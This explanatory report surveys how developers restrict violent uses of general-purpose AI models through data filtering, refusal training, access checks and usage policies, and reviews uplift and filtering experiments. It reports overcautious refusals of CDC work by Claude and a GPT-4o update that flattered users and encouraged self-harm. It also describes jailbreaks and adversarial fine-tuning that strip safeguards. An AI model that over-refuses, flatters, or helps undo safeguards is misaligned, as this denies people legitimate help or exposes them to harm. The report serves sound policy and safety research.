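# Restricting the violent uses of general-purpose AI models: what training and policy can do, and where they stop

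## What can be restricted in a general-purpose model, and by what means

A general-purpose AI model is a program trained on a broad range of text, images or other data that can do many tasks without being built for each one. The same model may summarise a contract, write code and answer a question about virology. Some of its abilities would also help a person commit violence. Developers try to prevent this by leaving certain subjects out of the training data, training the model to decline certain requests, checking who their customers are, and writing limits into licences and contracts.

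Much of the knowledge at issue is dual-use, meaning it can serve both peaceful and violent ends. Information about pathogens from a model helps a researcher work on a vaccine, but it could also help someone else modify a dangerous pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives this example in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a guide to safeguards against biological misuse.

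### From training data to release

Most of these models are neural networks, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake, and after enough adjustments the weights contain what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it.

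*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey to which more than 100 experts contributed, divides the making of a model into stages. The developer first collects and cleans the data, then pretrains the model on billions or trillions of examples. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not been specifically trained in how to respond to requests.

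Post-training shapes how a model responds to requests. In one common method, the developer trains the model to imitate examples of good answers. In another, human raters judge the model's answers, and the training algorithm rewards the kind they prefer. Much of this work is fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Anyone with the model's weights can fine-tune it. Developing a leading model from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but fine-tuning one costs far less, so a person who could never have afforded to build the model may still be able to alter it.

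Developers rarely offer a model by itself. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other software. This software may include a filter, a program that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks harmful content. The filter is separate from the model's weights, so anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can run the model without it.

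A model can reach its users in three main ways. Users of a hosted model send requests to servers that the developer or its partner controls, and never hold the weights. A customer with secret or sensitive work may instead have the model installed on its own closed network, where the developer has no connection to it. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. Most developers of open-weight models withhold the training data and code, and some attach a restrictive licence, as Meta did with its Llama models, though people often call these models open source.

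### Capability, inclination and permission

Suppose a user asks a model how to grow a dangerous bacterium in quantity. If the model never learned the subject, it may give a vague or mistaken answer, and the limit is on its capability. If it learned the subject but declines to answer, the limit is on its inclination. If it would answer, but the user has no account or has signed terms that forbid the question, the limit is on the user's permission.

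Developers can limit a model's capabilities in two ways. Data filtering removes text on chosen subjects before training. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge. The case for filtering early rests on evidence, cited in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards.

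A prompt can't extract information that the model never learned. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written at the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, describes this as the main advantage of filtering training data. But a user who has the missing information can supply it by pasting in a document or connecting the model to a search tool. A user with access to the weights can also train the model on it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) lists both as ways around any limit on capability.

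Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests for reasons of safety or policy. The developer includes refusals among the examples of good answers, next to helpful answers to harmless questions, or rewards the model for refusing when it should. This changes the model's inclination to answer, but the knowledge stays in the weights. The Frontier Model Forum describes safety training as a change to surface behaviour that leaves the underlying capability as it was. A user may get past the training with a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to make the model answer where it would otherwise decline. Someone with the weights may get past it with adversarial fine-tuning, which is fine-tuning intended to restore knowledge or behaviour that the developer restricted.

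Permission covers every restriction that applies to the user and leaves the model unchanged. A hosting company can ask customers to prove their identity, refuse service in countries under sanctions, or open some functions only to verified researchers. Usage policies, which are the developer's written rules on what customers may do with a model, also set limits, as do licences and negotiated contracts. An identity check blocks a person before they can use the model, but a licence clause depends on somebody noticing the breach and having a remedy.

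Filters and monitoring fit this scheme less neatly, and the Forum puts them in a separate category, "detection and intervention". They are closest to permission, because they leave the weights unchanged and enforce a rule about which requests and answers may pass. They also share permission's main weakness, which is that they work only while whoever runs the system has an interest in enforcing the rule.

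Limits on a model's capability and limits on its inclination can look alike from outside. An official who asks a model a hundred dangerous questions and gets only useless answers does not yet know whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. The difference may matter little in day-to-day use of a hosted model, but it is decisive for an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge open-weight models by what a well-resourced outsider could extract through fine-tuning.

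The methods also differ in how well they distinguish between users. Data filtering gives every user the same model, so a vaccine laboratory and a poisoner face the same gaps in its knowledge. A model trained to refuse can respond only to what appears in the conversation, where users can lie. An access check can take account of who the user is, so it is well suited to cases where the same knowledge is appropriate for one user and dangerous in the hands of another.

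### Who holds the means after release

Before release the developer holds all of them. Afterwards it depends on where the weights are.

The developer of a hosted model keeps nearly all control over it. The developer can check customers, watch for misuse, fix a fault for all users at once, or withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so it restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues use this case to show what hosting allows. But some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model through the company's own servers, and Tse and colleagues note that customers can override safety training this way too.

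A developer can do much less to restrict a model on a closed network. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California gives the best public description, in a lawsuit between Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the US Department of War. Once the department has installed a model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see the department's prompts. It also cannot send out a correction as a software company would, because a changed model is a new model that has to replace the old one entirely. The department and the cloud providers test each new model before the department uses it. These facts were undisputed, but they concern one company's arrangement, and another contract might give the developer more or less control.

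A developer that releases a model's weights gives up control of every copy. Users can switch off filters, fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests, and share the result. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists options available to developers of closed models, including disrupting misuse, improving safeguards, controlling access and withdrawing a model, and describes them as permanently lost once the weights are released. OpenAI could retract its GPT-4o update, but it cannot recall gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

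Websites that distribute models have some influence because they can take down a harmful version. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier to casual misuse, though a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. When people upload modified versions of a model, the original licence restrictions do not reliably carry over. A stolen closed model would be in much the same position as an open one, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

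| What someone might change | Hosted model | Model on a customer's closed network | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and capability | Developer, by retraining; customers in part, where the developer offers fine-tuning | Developer, by supplying a new model that the customer accepts | Anyone with the weights and the means to train them |
| Refusals | Developer, at any time; customers in part, through fine-tuning | Developer, by supplying a new model that the customer accepts | Anyone with the weights and the means to train them |
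| Filters and monitoring | Developer or hosting partner | Customer, and whoever runs the network for it | Whoever runs the copy |
| Who gets access | Developer or hosting partner | Customer | Nobody centrally; websites control only their own copies |
| Written terms | Developer, who can watch for breaches and close accounts | Developer and customer by agreement; the developer cannot see breaches | Developer, by licence, with little sight of breaches |
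| Withdrawal of the model | Developer | Customer | Nobody |

The middle column is based on the Claude case. A customer that held the weights outright and was allowed to train them would be closer to the next column to the right.

### Private attackers and armed forces

Developers designed most of these measures to stop private individuals from getting help with an attack. Such attacks are already illegal, so hardly anyone disputes that the model should refuse to help. But attackers are hard to recognise. An attacker may ask about toxins in exactly the same words as a student, and can spread the question over several accounts or break it into harmless-looking pieces. It is also hard to say how much more a person can achieve with the model than with other available means, such as textbooks, search engines and other models. Researchers call this difference uplift.

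A state's armed forces pose almost the opposite problem. The developer knows who they are because they have signed a contract. They may lawfully use violence, within limits set by domestic law and the law of war, and they employ their own lawyers and technical experts. They may see a refusal as simply a fault in the product. The main question is then who decides which lawful uses of force the model may support, rather than whether the model can spot a bad actor.

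The lawsuit arose from a dispute over an "all lawful uses" clause, a contract term that lets a government customer use a model for anything the law allows. The Department of War wanted the clause. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to give up two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, which involves weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Both restrictions were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and it could not see directly whether the department kept to them.

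The strongest measures against private attackers do little to restrict military use. Filtering out nerve-agent chemistry does not stop a model from sorting surveillance records or ranking targets, because those tasks use the general reading and analysis skills that every customer pays for. An identity check also does little when the customer's identity is known and its authority is in dispute.

### What to ask of any restriction

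Restrictions on a model differ greatly in what they remove. A developer that says its model "will not help" with biological weapons may have filtered the training data, trained the model to refuse, put a filter in front of it, or only written a sentence in its usage policy. The effect of a restriction also depends on uplift, which is how much the model adds to what people can already do without it. Tse and colleagues reason that releasing a model adds little risk if it only repeats what is easy to find elsewhere. By the same reasoning, restricting such a model removes little risk.

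How well a restriction holds depends on who is trying to undo it and how much work they can put in. Tamper resistance, the engineers' term for how much modification of the weights a restriction withstands, is always a matter of degree. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make the work onerous. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools; skilled developers, who can fine-tune on a single machine; professional teams; and actors with resources close to those of the original developer. The largest models need a lot of computing power to run and retrain, which keeps many people from doing either. This protection is limited, because a capable team has to strip the safeguards only once. If it then publishes the altered model, ordinary users can download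 it without any skill.

Finally, a restriction can block legitimate work, which a test that counts only harmful answers will not measure. The value of the model's help can depend on context. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a question about the weak points in a country's defences against biological attack, which is useful both to the planner who must repair them and to a person who would exploit them. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused requests that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, made for its own work, and Anthropic had to arrange with its partners for the agency to use the model in a way that suited its mission. A graduate student with the same question probably could not get a developer to do that.

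## Deciding which violent uses to restrict

A developer that wants to keep a model from helping with violence has to decide which kinds of help to restrict. It can't simply remove every ability that is useful for violence, because most of these abilities are not separable, meaning that removing or blocking them would make the rest of the model less useful. Someone who plans an attack needs to read, calculate, write and organise, and so does nearly everyone else who uses a model.

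How well a violent use can be separated from peaceful ones depends on whether anyone can describe the dangerous part precisely enough to filter for it, and on whether peaceful work needs it too. How much uplift the model gives also matters. The answers differ greatly among knowledge of CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons, finding flaws in software, recognising objects in images, and planning and summarising.

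### Four abilities compared

Knowledge specific to CBRN weapons is the easiest to specify. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits producing fissile material, designing a nuclear device, and altering a biological or chemical agent to make it more lethal, more transmissible or harder to detect. An expert could use these descriptions to decide which documents to leave out of training, and most customers would never notice that they were missing. The customers who would notice include vaccine researchers, who study how pathogens spread, and engineers who enrich uranium for power stations. Life scientists can apply for adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's verification programme.

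Making a biological weapon takes both weapon-specific knowledge and ordinary laboratory skills that biology students learn, such as keeping cells alive, copying DNA and measuring small volumes of liquid accurately. A model without knowledge of these skills would be of little use to a biology laboratory, so a developer can remove knowledge of the specialised steps but has to leave knowledge of the ordinary ones.

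Harmful uses are harder to separate from legitimate ones in software. To repair a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider take control of a program, an engineer first has to find it by reading the code and running experiments, as an attacker would. A developer can identify some products of an attack, such as ransomware, but it can't separate searching for flaws to fix from searching for flaws to exploit. Anthropic forbids users to look for vulnerabilities without the permission of the system's owner, but allows the same work on systems that they own or have authority to test. A model can't tell from the code whether a user has permission, so the developer has to check the customer. Both Anthropic and OpenAI open more of their models' cyber abilities to users they have vetted.

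A model that can find a lorry in an aerial photograph can also find a military lorry. Rescue teams, farmers and map-makers want this ability, and an artillery unit could use it without modification. A developer could leave pictures of tanks and missile launchers out of the training data, but a user could supply labelled pictures of whatever was missing. Armies also attack cars, bridges, houses and people, which any useful image model has to recognise. A developer therefore has no set of dangerous pictures comparable to the technical literature on nerve agents to remove from the training data.

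Developers restrict image analysis according to what the user does with the result. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid real-time biometric identification in public spaces and facial recognition databases built without consent. Anthropic forbids tracking people without their consent, and gives facial recognition and battlefield management as examples. An army can already buy specialized image-recognition software, so a general-purpose model may provide little uplift on this one task.

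Planning and summarising are the least separable of the four. In an early statement on national security, OpenAI gave the example of the US Agency for International Development, whose staff used ChatGPT to reduce their administrative work. The US military had already tested language models for planning responses to global crises, in an exercise that Bloomberg reported and The Verge's *OpenAI is softening its stance on military use* mentioned in January 2024. An aid agency and an army headquarters both need a model that can read long reports, pick out what matters and propose a schedule. An army probably benefits by saving staff time and getting through more material, which is harder to measure than whether a novice can grow a culture.

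A developer can limit recognition and planning only by restricting what people do with them. It can refuse a customer, write a rule about targeting, or train the model to decline when a conversation makes the purpose obvious. Even a rule about purpose may be hard to write. OpenAI rejects a general line between attack and defence in its principles for national security partnerships, arguing that the same operation may count as either depending on its context and intended effects.

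### How much help a model gives

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, who each worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without their safety filters.

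All participants had the same five tasks, which together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a stand-in virus, and measuring RNA. They received no protocol and weren't told which materials to use.

The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models did so (5.2%), as did five with only the internet (6.6%). With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, though the model group also succeeded about six days sooner.

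Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that access to a model multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, so the result is compatible with no effect, or even with a lower chance of success. They put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. People with models also got further before they failed, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

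This may be partly because novices don't know when a model is wrong. In the DNA task the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

These results offer little reassurance. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and at the rates they got, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. However, they made the work easier than it would be for an attacker, who would also have to obtain the materials, equip a laboratory and join the steps into one project. The Frontier Model Forum, one of two funders, had no authority over the design but had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication.

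The authors warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case. Specialised biology tools have improved since, and people may learn to get more out of a model than these participants did. The trial also did not include trained biologists, who are better able to spot a wrong answer and ask a useful follow-up question. It gives a baseline for novices using mid-2025 models, and developers need new measurements for each later generation.

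The gain in the trial appeared in growing cells, which is ordinary laboratory work, so a developer can't remove that help without making the model worse for peaceful users. Filtering out texts about weapons would probably have left most of the measured benefit in place. But the participants never needed weapon-specific knowledge, so the trial can't show how much it would have added. The case for removing that knowledge rests more on how little peaceful users would lose and how severe the harm could be than on any measured uplift.

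These results also apply poorly to software. A novice in a laboratory has to turn a model's answer into physical work, whereas code that a model writes may run without changes. An equally good answer could therefore give a computer attacker much more uplift than it gives the novice.

### What the companies forbid

The wording of a usage policy guides the model's training as well as setting the terms for customers. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that many developers say they train models on human ratings to make them less likely to produce what the policy forbids. For Llama 2, Meta listed terrorism and other crimes among the risks that this training should reduce, and the list corresponded to the policy in the model's licence.

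Among the general policies in force in late 2026, Anthropic's is the most detailed on weapons, while Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has no clause on them. xAI, which develops the Grok models, now publishes its policy under the name SpaceXSI (2026). That policy mentions only the most destructive weapons.

| Company | Weapons | Violence | Military work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No development, procurement or use of weapons, including conventional ones | No terrorism, violence or threats | National security uses need OpenAI's approval |
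| Anthropic | No designing, making or testing of weapons; no targeting or fire control; no arming of drones | No violence, intimidation or support for violent extremists | No battlefield management; contracts with some governments may set different limits |
| Google | No specific clause | No content that facilitates violence or terrorism | No specific clause |
| SpaceXSI | No development of biological weapons, chemical weapons or weapons of mass destruction | No "critically harming" human life; no pro-terrorist activity | No specific clause |

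Meta has separate policies for different products. People who download Llama 4 accept the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, whose list of forbidden uses begins with illegal activity such as violence or terrorism. Customers who use Meta's hosted models through its API accept another policy, which Meta incorporates into its terms of service, according to ConductAtlas, a website that records changes in such documents.

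A policy with no clause on weapons may still forbid military uses. Google forbids content that facilitates violence, and SpaceXSI forbids critically harming human life. Read literally, either rule would cover a request to plan an air strike. But because the rules are so general, each company has to decide whether they apply to lawful warfare, and customers can't tell in advance what it will decide. Google also reserves the right to make exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm.

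Detailed rules are easier to apply, but they can miss less distinctive kinds of help. For example, Anthropic names targeting and fire control, but a summary of an enemy's supply reports may support the same attack without counting as either.

OpenAI and Anthropic also allow exceptions to their rules. OpenAI may exempt a partner from certain restrictions for an approved use, under set conditions. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges that the remaining limits and safeguards are adequate. The published policies therefore cover ordinary customers, but an official can't tell from them what an army with its own contract may do.

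The usual penalty for breaking a policy is losing the account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes revoking access when the company detects someone who may be planning violence.

### How the rules changed

In January 2024, OpenAI removed its explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept its ban on developing weapons, as The Verge noted, citing The Intercept. In its list of changes, OpenAI describes that revision only as making the policy clearer and adding guidance for particular services. It tightened the rules in October 2026, when it announced that customers would need its approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses. This partly revives an older practice, since until November 2022 OpenAI required all developers to register the applications they built on its models.

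Google's best-known change concerned what the company itself would build. In its 2018 AI principles, Google promised not to design or deploy weapons or other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, though it said it would continue other work with the military. It dropped the promise in February 2025. In the announcement, which Common Dreams (2025) carried, Google argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should create AI that supports national security, among other aims. The revised *AI Principles* no longer rule out weapons work, but they set standards for how Google does its work, including appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

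Anthropic kept its ban on weapons but allowed exceptions. The ban in its *Usage Policy* (2024) was fairly general. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) linked the company's revisions to its models' growing capabilities and the new ways people were using them. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) shows that the weapons clause still lacked its present wording on targeting and drones in April 2026. The wording has since become stricter for ordinary customers, while some governments can negotiate different terms.

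Each company made these changes on its own authority. Companies can therefore adapt a general usage policy quickly when models improve, but the policy gives only weak assurance of what they will restrict in the future.

### Should a company forbid more than the law does?

The disagreement concerns conventional force used by states, since international treaties already prohibit biological and chemical weapons.

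The case for a broad ban on weapons and military work rests on the difficulty of separating a model's harmful abilities from its useful ones. A company that can't remove the ability to plan or to recognise a target can still refuse customers who would use it for an attack. The rule is simple to apply, because staff mostly have to ask who the customer is. It is also hard to weaken gradually by allowing one project after another.

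A ban on military use also blocks a great deal of harmless and protective work, since armies translate documents, schedule repairs and defend their networks. In *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), OpenAI names cyber defence and biological security as areas where AI can give defenders a real advantage, and says in its principles that democracies should not have to go without tools that their adversaries use. Supporters of a ban can answer that almost every army describes its work as defence. They have more trouble with the fact that OpenAI and Google both withdrew commitments of this kind, and that a company that holds out alone may simply pass the work to a competitor.

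Narrow prohibitions avoid much of that downside. In its principles, OpenAI rules out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions made without appropriate human judgment (including decisions to use force), and uses that evade the law or oversight. Limits like these target grave harms and allow most defence work. They also suit recognition and planning, which a developer can restrict only by specifying which uses are prohibited.

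The effect of requiring appropriate human judgment depends on how that judgment is defined. OpenAI says people must make informed decisions about matters such as the type of target, the area and the length of time, but need not decide on every action a system takes. An autonomous weapon could operate within those limits. OpenAI states that its contract with the US Department of War separately forbids using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but its general principles are less restrictive. The company also recognises that human reviewers may defer to a system or lack the time to check it.

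Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a narrow limit is being followed. When OpenAI announced its agreement with the department, The Intercept (2026) objected that the company had published only fragments of the text, which left the public to trust OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, President Trump, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. A broad ban is easier for outsiders to check, because any military contract would breach it.

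A third view is that companies should follow the law and leave the rest to elected governments. Voters did not choose an AI company's managers, and a law binds every supplier, so no company loses business by obeying it. OpenAI accepts much of this argument. It wants accountable democratic institutions to decide how governments use AI, and in July 2026 it said it supported legislation on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-risk military uses.

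The best objection to leaving these restrictions to legislation is that the legislation has to exist first. Until it does, a lawful use may be one that legislators never considered, and the government that wants to use the model plays a large part in interpreting and changing the law. A company that sells in many countries also faces governments that recognise very different limits. OpenAI partly concedes this, writing that some legal and oversight frameworks may need to change before it would be appropriate to deploy a model. A company that prefers to leave the matter to law still needs its own rules in the meantime, and OpenAI has chosen narrow prohibitions.

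## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Data filtering, which happens before the model is trained, is the earliest technical restriction a developer can apply. It is best suited to knowledge specific to CBRN weapons, because few customers would miss it.

Finding the documents to remove is difficult. A pretraining dataset contains hundreds of millions of documents, so the developer needs a program that can sort them using little compute. A stricter program leaves fewer dangerous documents for the model to learn from, but it also throws out more harmless ones, and the model loses knowledge that peaceful users want.

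Several leading AI developers mention filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) noted in *Deep Ignorance* that none of them had given precise details about what they removed, how they found it or how they measured the effect. Their own experiment provides some published details of this kind. It was a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a research group that releases open-weight models.

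### How the filter works

The researchers wanted a model that knew as little as possible about biology relevant to weapons. They started from 24,453 documents, mostly scientific papers, that another group had collected on subjects such as virology and the genetic engineering of viruses. They used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract characteristic terms from them. The finished list had about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the experiment.

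A program then searches every document in the training data for these terms and keeps any document that contains fewer than two. This search clears about 92% of the pretraining documents and needs no specialised chips. But it is crude, because a public-health leaflet or a newspaper report on an epidemic may contain several of the terms without teaching anyone how to make a weapon.

A classifier, a small model trained to sort text into categories, can then check the documents the search flagged. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on 198,184 examples, including papers on sensitive biology, papers on general biology and ordinary text. It estimates how likely each document is to be unsafe, and the program removes those that score above a set threshold. Running the classifier took only about 0.83% as much computation as training the main model, partly because the keyword search had cleared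 most of the data.

Finally, the researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They trained each model on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), with a larger share of high-quality and specialised text in the last 50 billion. They trained one model, the baseline, on unfiltered data.

The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keyword search had flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the final phase. The weak filter worked the same way in pretraining but added the classifier in the final phase, where it removed only 4.96% of the documents. Both filters therefore relied mostly on the keyword list alone.

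Even with so much text removed from their training data, the filtered models did about as well as the baseline on four standard tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. EleutherAI saw slight losses from the strong filter on one of them, MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects. The group was surprised that the damage was so small, and came to think that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. The paper, however, warns that removing this much text could affect a model in ways that standard tests don't detect.

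### What WMDP-Bio measures

The researchers tested the models' knowledge of sensitive biology with WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Subject experts wrote its multiple-choice questions, about 1,200 in total, with four options each. One question asks which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. Someone might need this kind of knowledge before starting work on a biological weapon, but the answers aren't dangerous in themselves, so researchers can share the benchmark openly.

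A low score suggests that a model lacks this background knowledge. A high score is much weaker evidence that the model could help make a weapon, which might also require interpreting images or using software tools. The exam doesn't test whether a model could work out why an experiment had failed, and it doesn't cover the manual skills that novices struggled with in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

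WMDP-Bio is imperfect even as a test of knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. A model that has learned patterns in how people write exams can therefore appear to know biology that it doesn't.

O'Brien and colleagues used two harder versions to reduce this problem. For the first, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For the second, with 1,076 questions, they measured the probability the model gave each answer separately, without showing it the options together, and counted the most probable answer as its choice. The filtered models did no better than random guessing on the second version. On the 868 multiple-choice questions they also scored below the baseline, though not as far below it as models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts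 a model's processing of a chosen subject.

These results may overstate how well the filter works, because the researchers built its keyword list from the same collection of papers that the exam questions came from. A developer trying to remove real weapons knowledge would have no exam that defined the target so clearly.

### How much fine-tuning a filtered model withstands

The researchers attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the collection of sensitive papers, going through it twice. Each attack used about 10,000 steps, or adjustments of the weights, and 305 million tokens, and took about 17 hours on two high-end chips.

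Every model's score rose, but the filtered models still finished noticeably below the baseline. Circuit breaking lost its effect early in the attack. The researchers estimate that filtering withstands more than ten times as much fine-tuning as such post-training methods. They also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles, much as a company might do with its own files. This harmless training undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores.

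Some of the publicity overstated the results. The filtered models learned some of the missing biology during the attack, but the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* quotes Stephen Casper, one of the lead authors, as saying the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". EleutherAI describes the models as tamper-resistant rather than tamper-robust, because it doesn't expect filtering to hold against unlimited high-quality training data.

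O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 training steps is a modest attack. Someone who can run 100 steps already has the chips, code and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training data would be harder to obtain. The WMDP datasets and exams cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of dangerous material would require rarer expertise. But nobody has measured how the effort spent on such a collection affects an attack's success. Much of the text a filter removes is also on the public web, where an attacker can look for it.

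The researchers tried to strengthen the protection by teaching the models falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the sensitive papers in two versions, one with errors a non-expert wouldn't notice and one with obvious errors, and added the rewritten papers to the final phase of training. The models became slightly slower to learn the real biology during an attack, but the researchers found no convincing gain over filtering alone. The false papers often raised the filtered models' exam scores, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions.

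### Choosing a classifier

Anthropic's own experiment shows that filtering depends heavily on the choice of classifier. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried six ways of detecting CBRN content, ranging from a search for particular names to a prompt that asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each document. They had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they used language models to write harmful and harmless examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on these, but running it on the whole dataset would have cost too much. A much smaller model, fine-tuned for the task, did almost as well.

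The researchers then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. They expected better results from having Claude 3.5 Sonnet recheck the documents that the small classifier had flagged, but the model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on CBRN questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that their artificial examples differed too much from real training documents. A developer may therefore not find out that a promising classifier doesn't work until they have paid to train a model on the filtered data.

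Filtering with the small classifier alone worked better, reducing the model's accuracy on the CBRN questions from 33.7% to 30.8% without a significant drop on any test of harmless abilities. Since random guessing scores 25%, the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance. Filtering removed 2.9 of those points, a third of the knowledge the test could detect.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic could have removed more text by lowering the filter's threshold, but stricter filtering mainly harmed the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. O'Brien and colleagues may have achieved a larger reduction because they deliberately erred toward filtering too much and had only one subject to cover. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

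### Filtering single tokens

A harmless document can contain a few informative words about a restricted subject. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, learned some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French phrase. A developer who filters whole documents must either keep the informative words or discard the harmless text around them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether filtering individual tokens avoids this choice.

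The researchers could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of closely related subjects such as biology.

Labelling tokens takes more work than labelling documents, because a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford first identified patterns of internal activity that occur when an existing language model processes medical text. They used these patterns to label the tokens in a sample of documents. They then trained a much smaller classifier on the sample, so that labelling the full dataset would take little compute.

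The researchers tried two ways of treating the medical tokens, neither of which trains the model to predict them. The milder one leaves the tokens in the text. The other, which they call removal, replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never receives it as input.

The compute slowdown measures the effect of filtering. It compares the computation used to train the filtered model with the estimated amount an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, removing tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for removing whole documents. Both figures grew with model size.

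A rough calculation shows what these figures mean. Suppose a developer trains a model on 20 tokens for each parameter, and training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter and token. A model with 1.8 billion parameters then needs 36 billion tokens, and its training takes

6 × (1.8 × 10⁹) × (3.6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁰ operations.

Dividing by 7,000 gives about 5.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, so the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with that much computation. With document filtering, the equivalent is about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations.

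Under the same assumptions, an unfiltered model trained with 5.6 × 10¹⁶ operations would have only about 22 million parameters, roughly a third as many as the smallest model in the main experiment. The 7,000-fold figure therefore appears to depend on extending the measured trend to smaller models. The equivalent model for document filtering would have about 330 million parameters, well within the tested range. Token filtering has a clear advantage, but the exact size of that advantage is less certain.

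Besides measuring how well their models predicted text, Rathi and Radford gave the largest ones two medical exams. The filtered models scored near chance. They did slightly worse than the baseline in biology and not noticeably worse in other sciences or the humanities. The model trained with token removal answered everyday health questions correctly far less often than the baseline. Some of the filtered models' answers were nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

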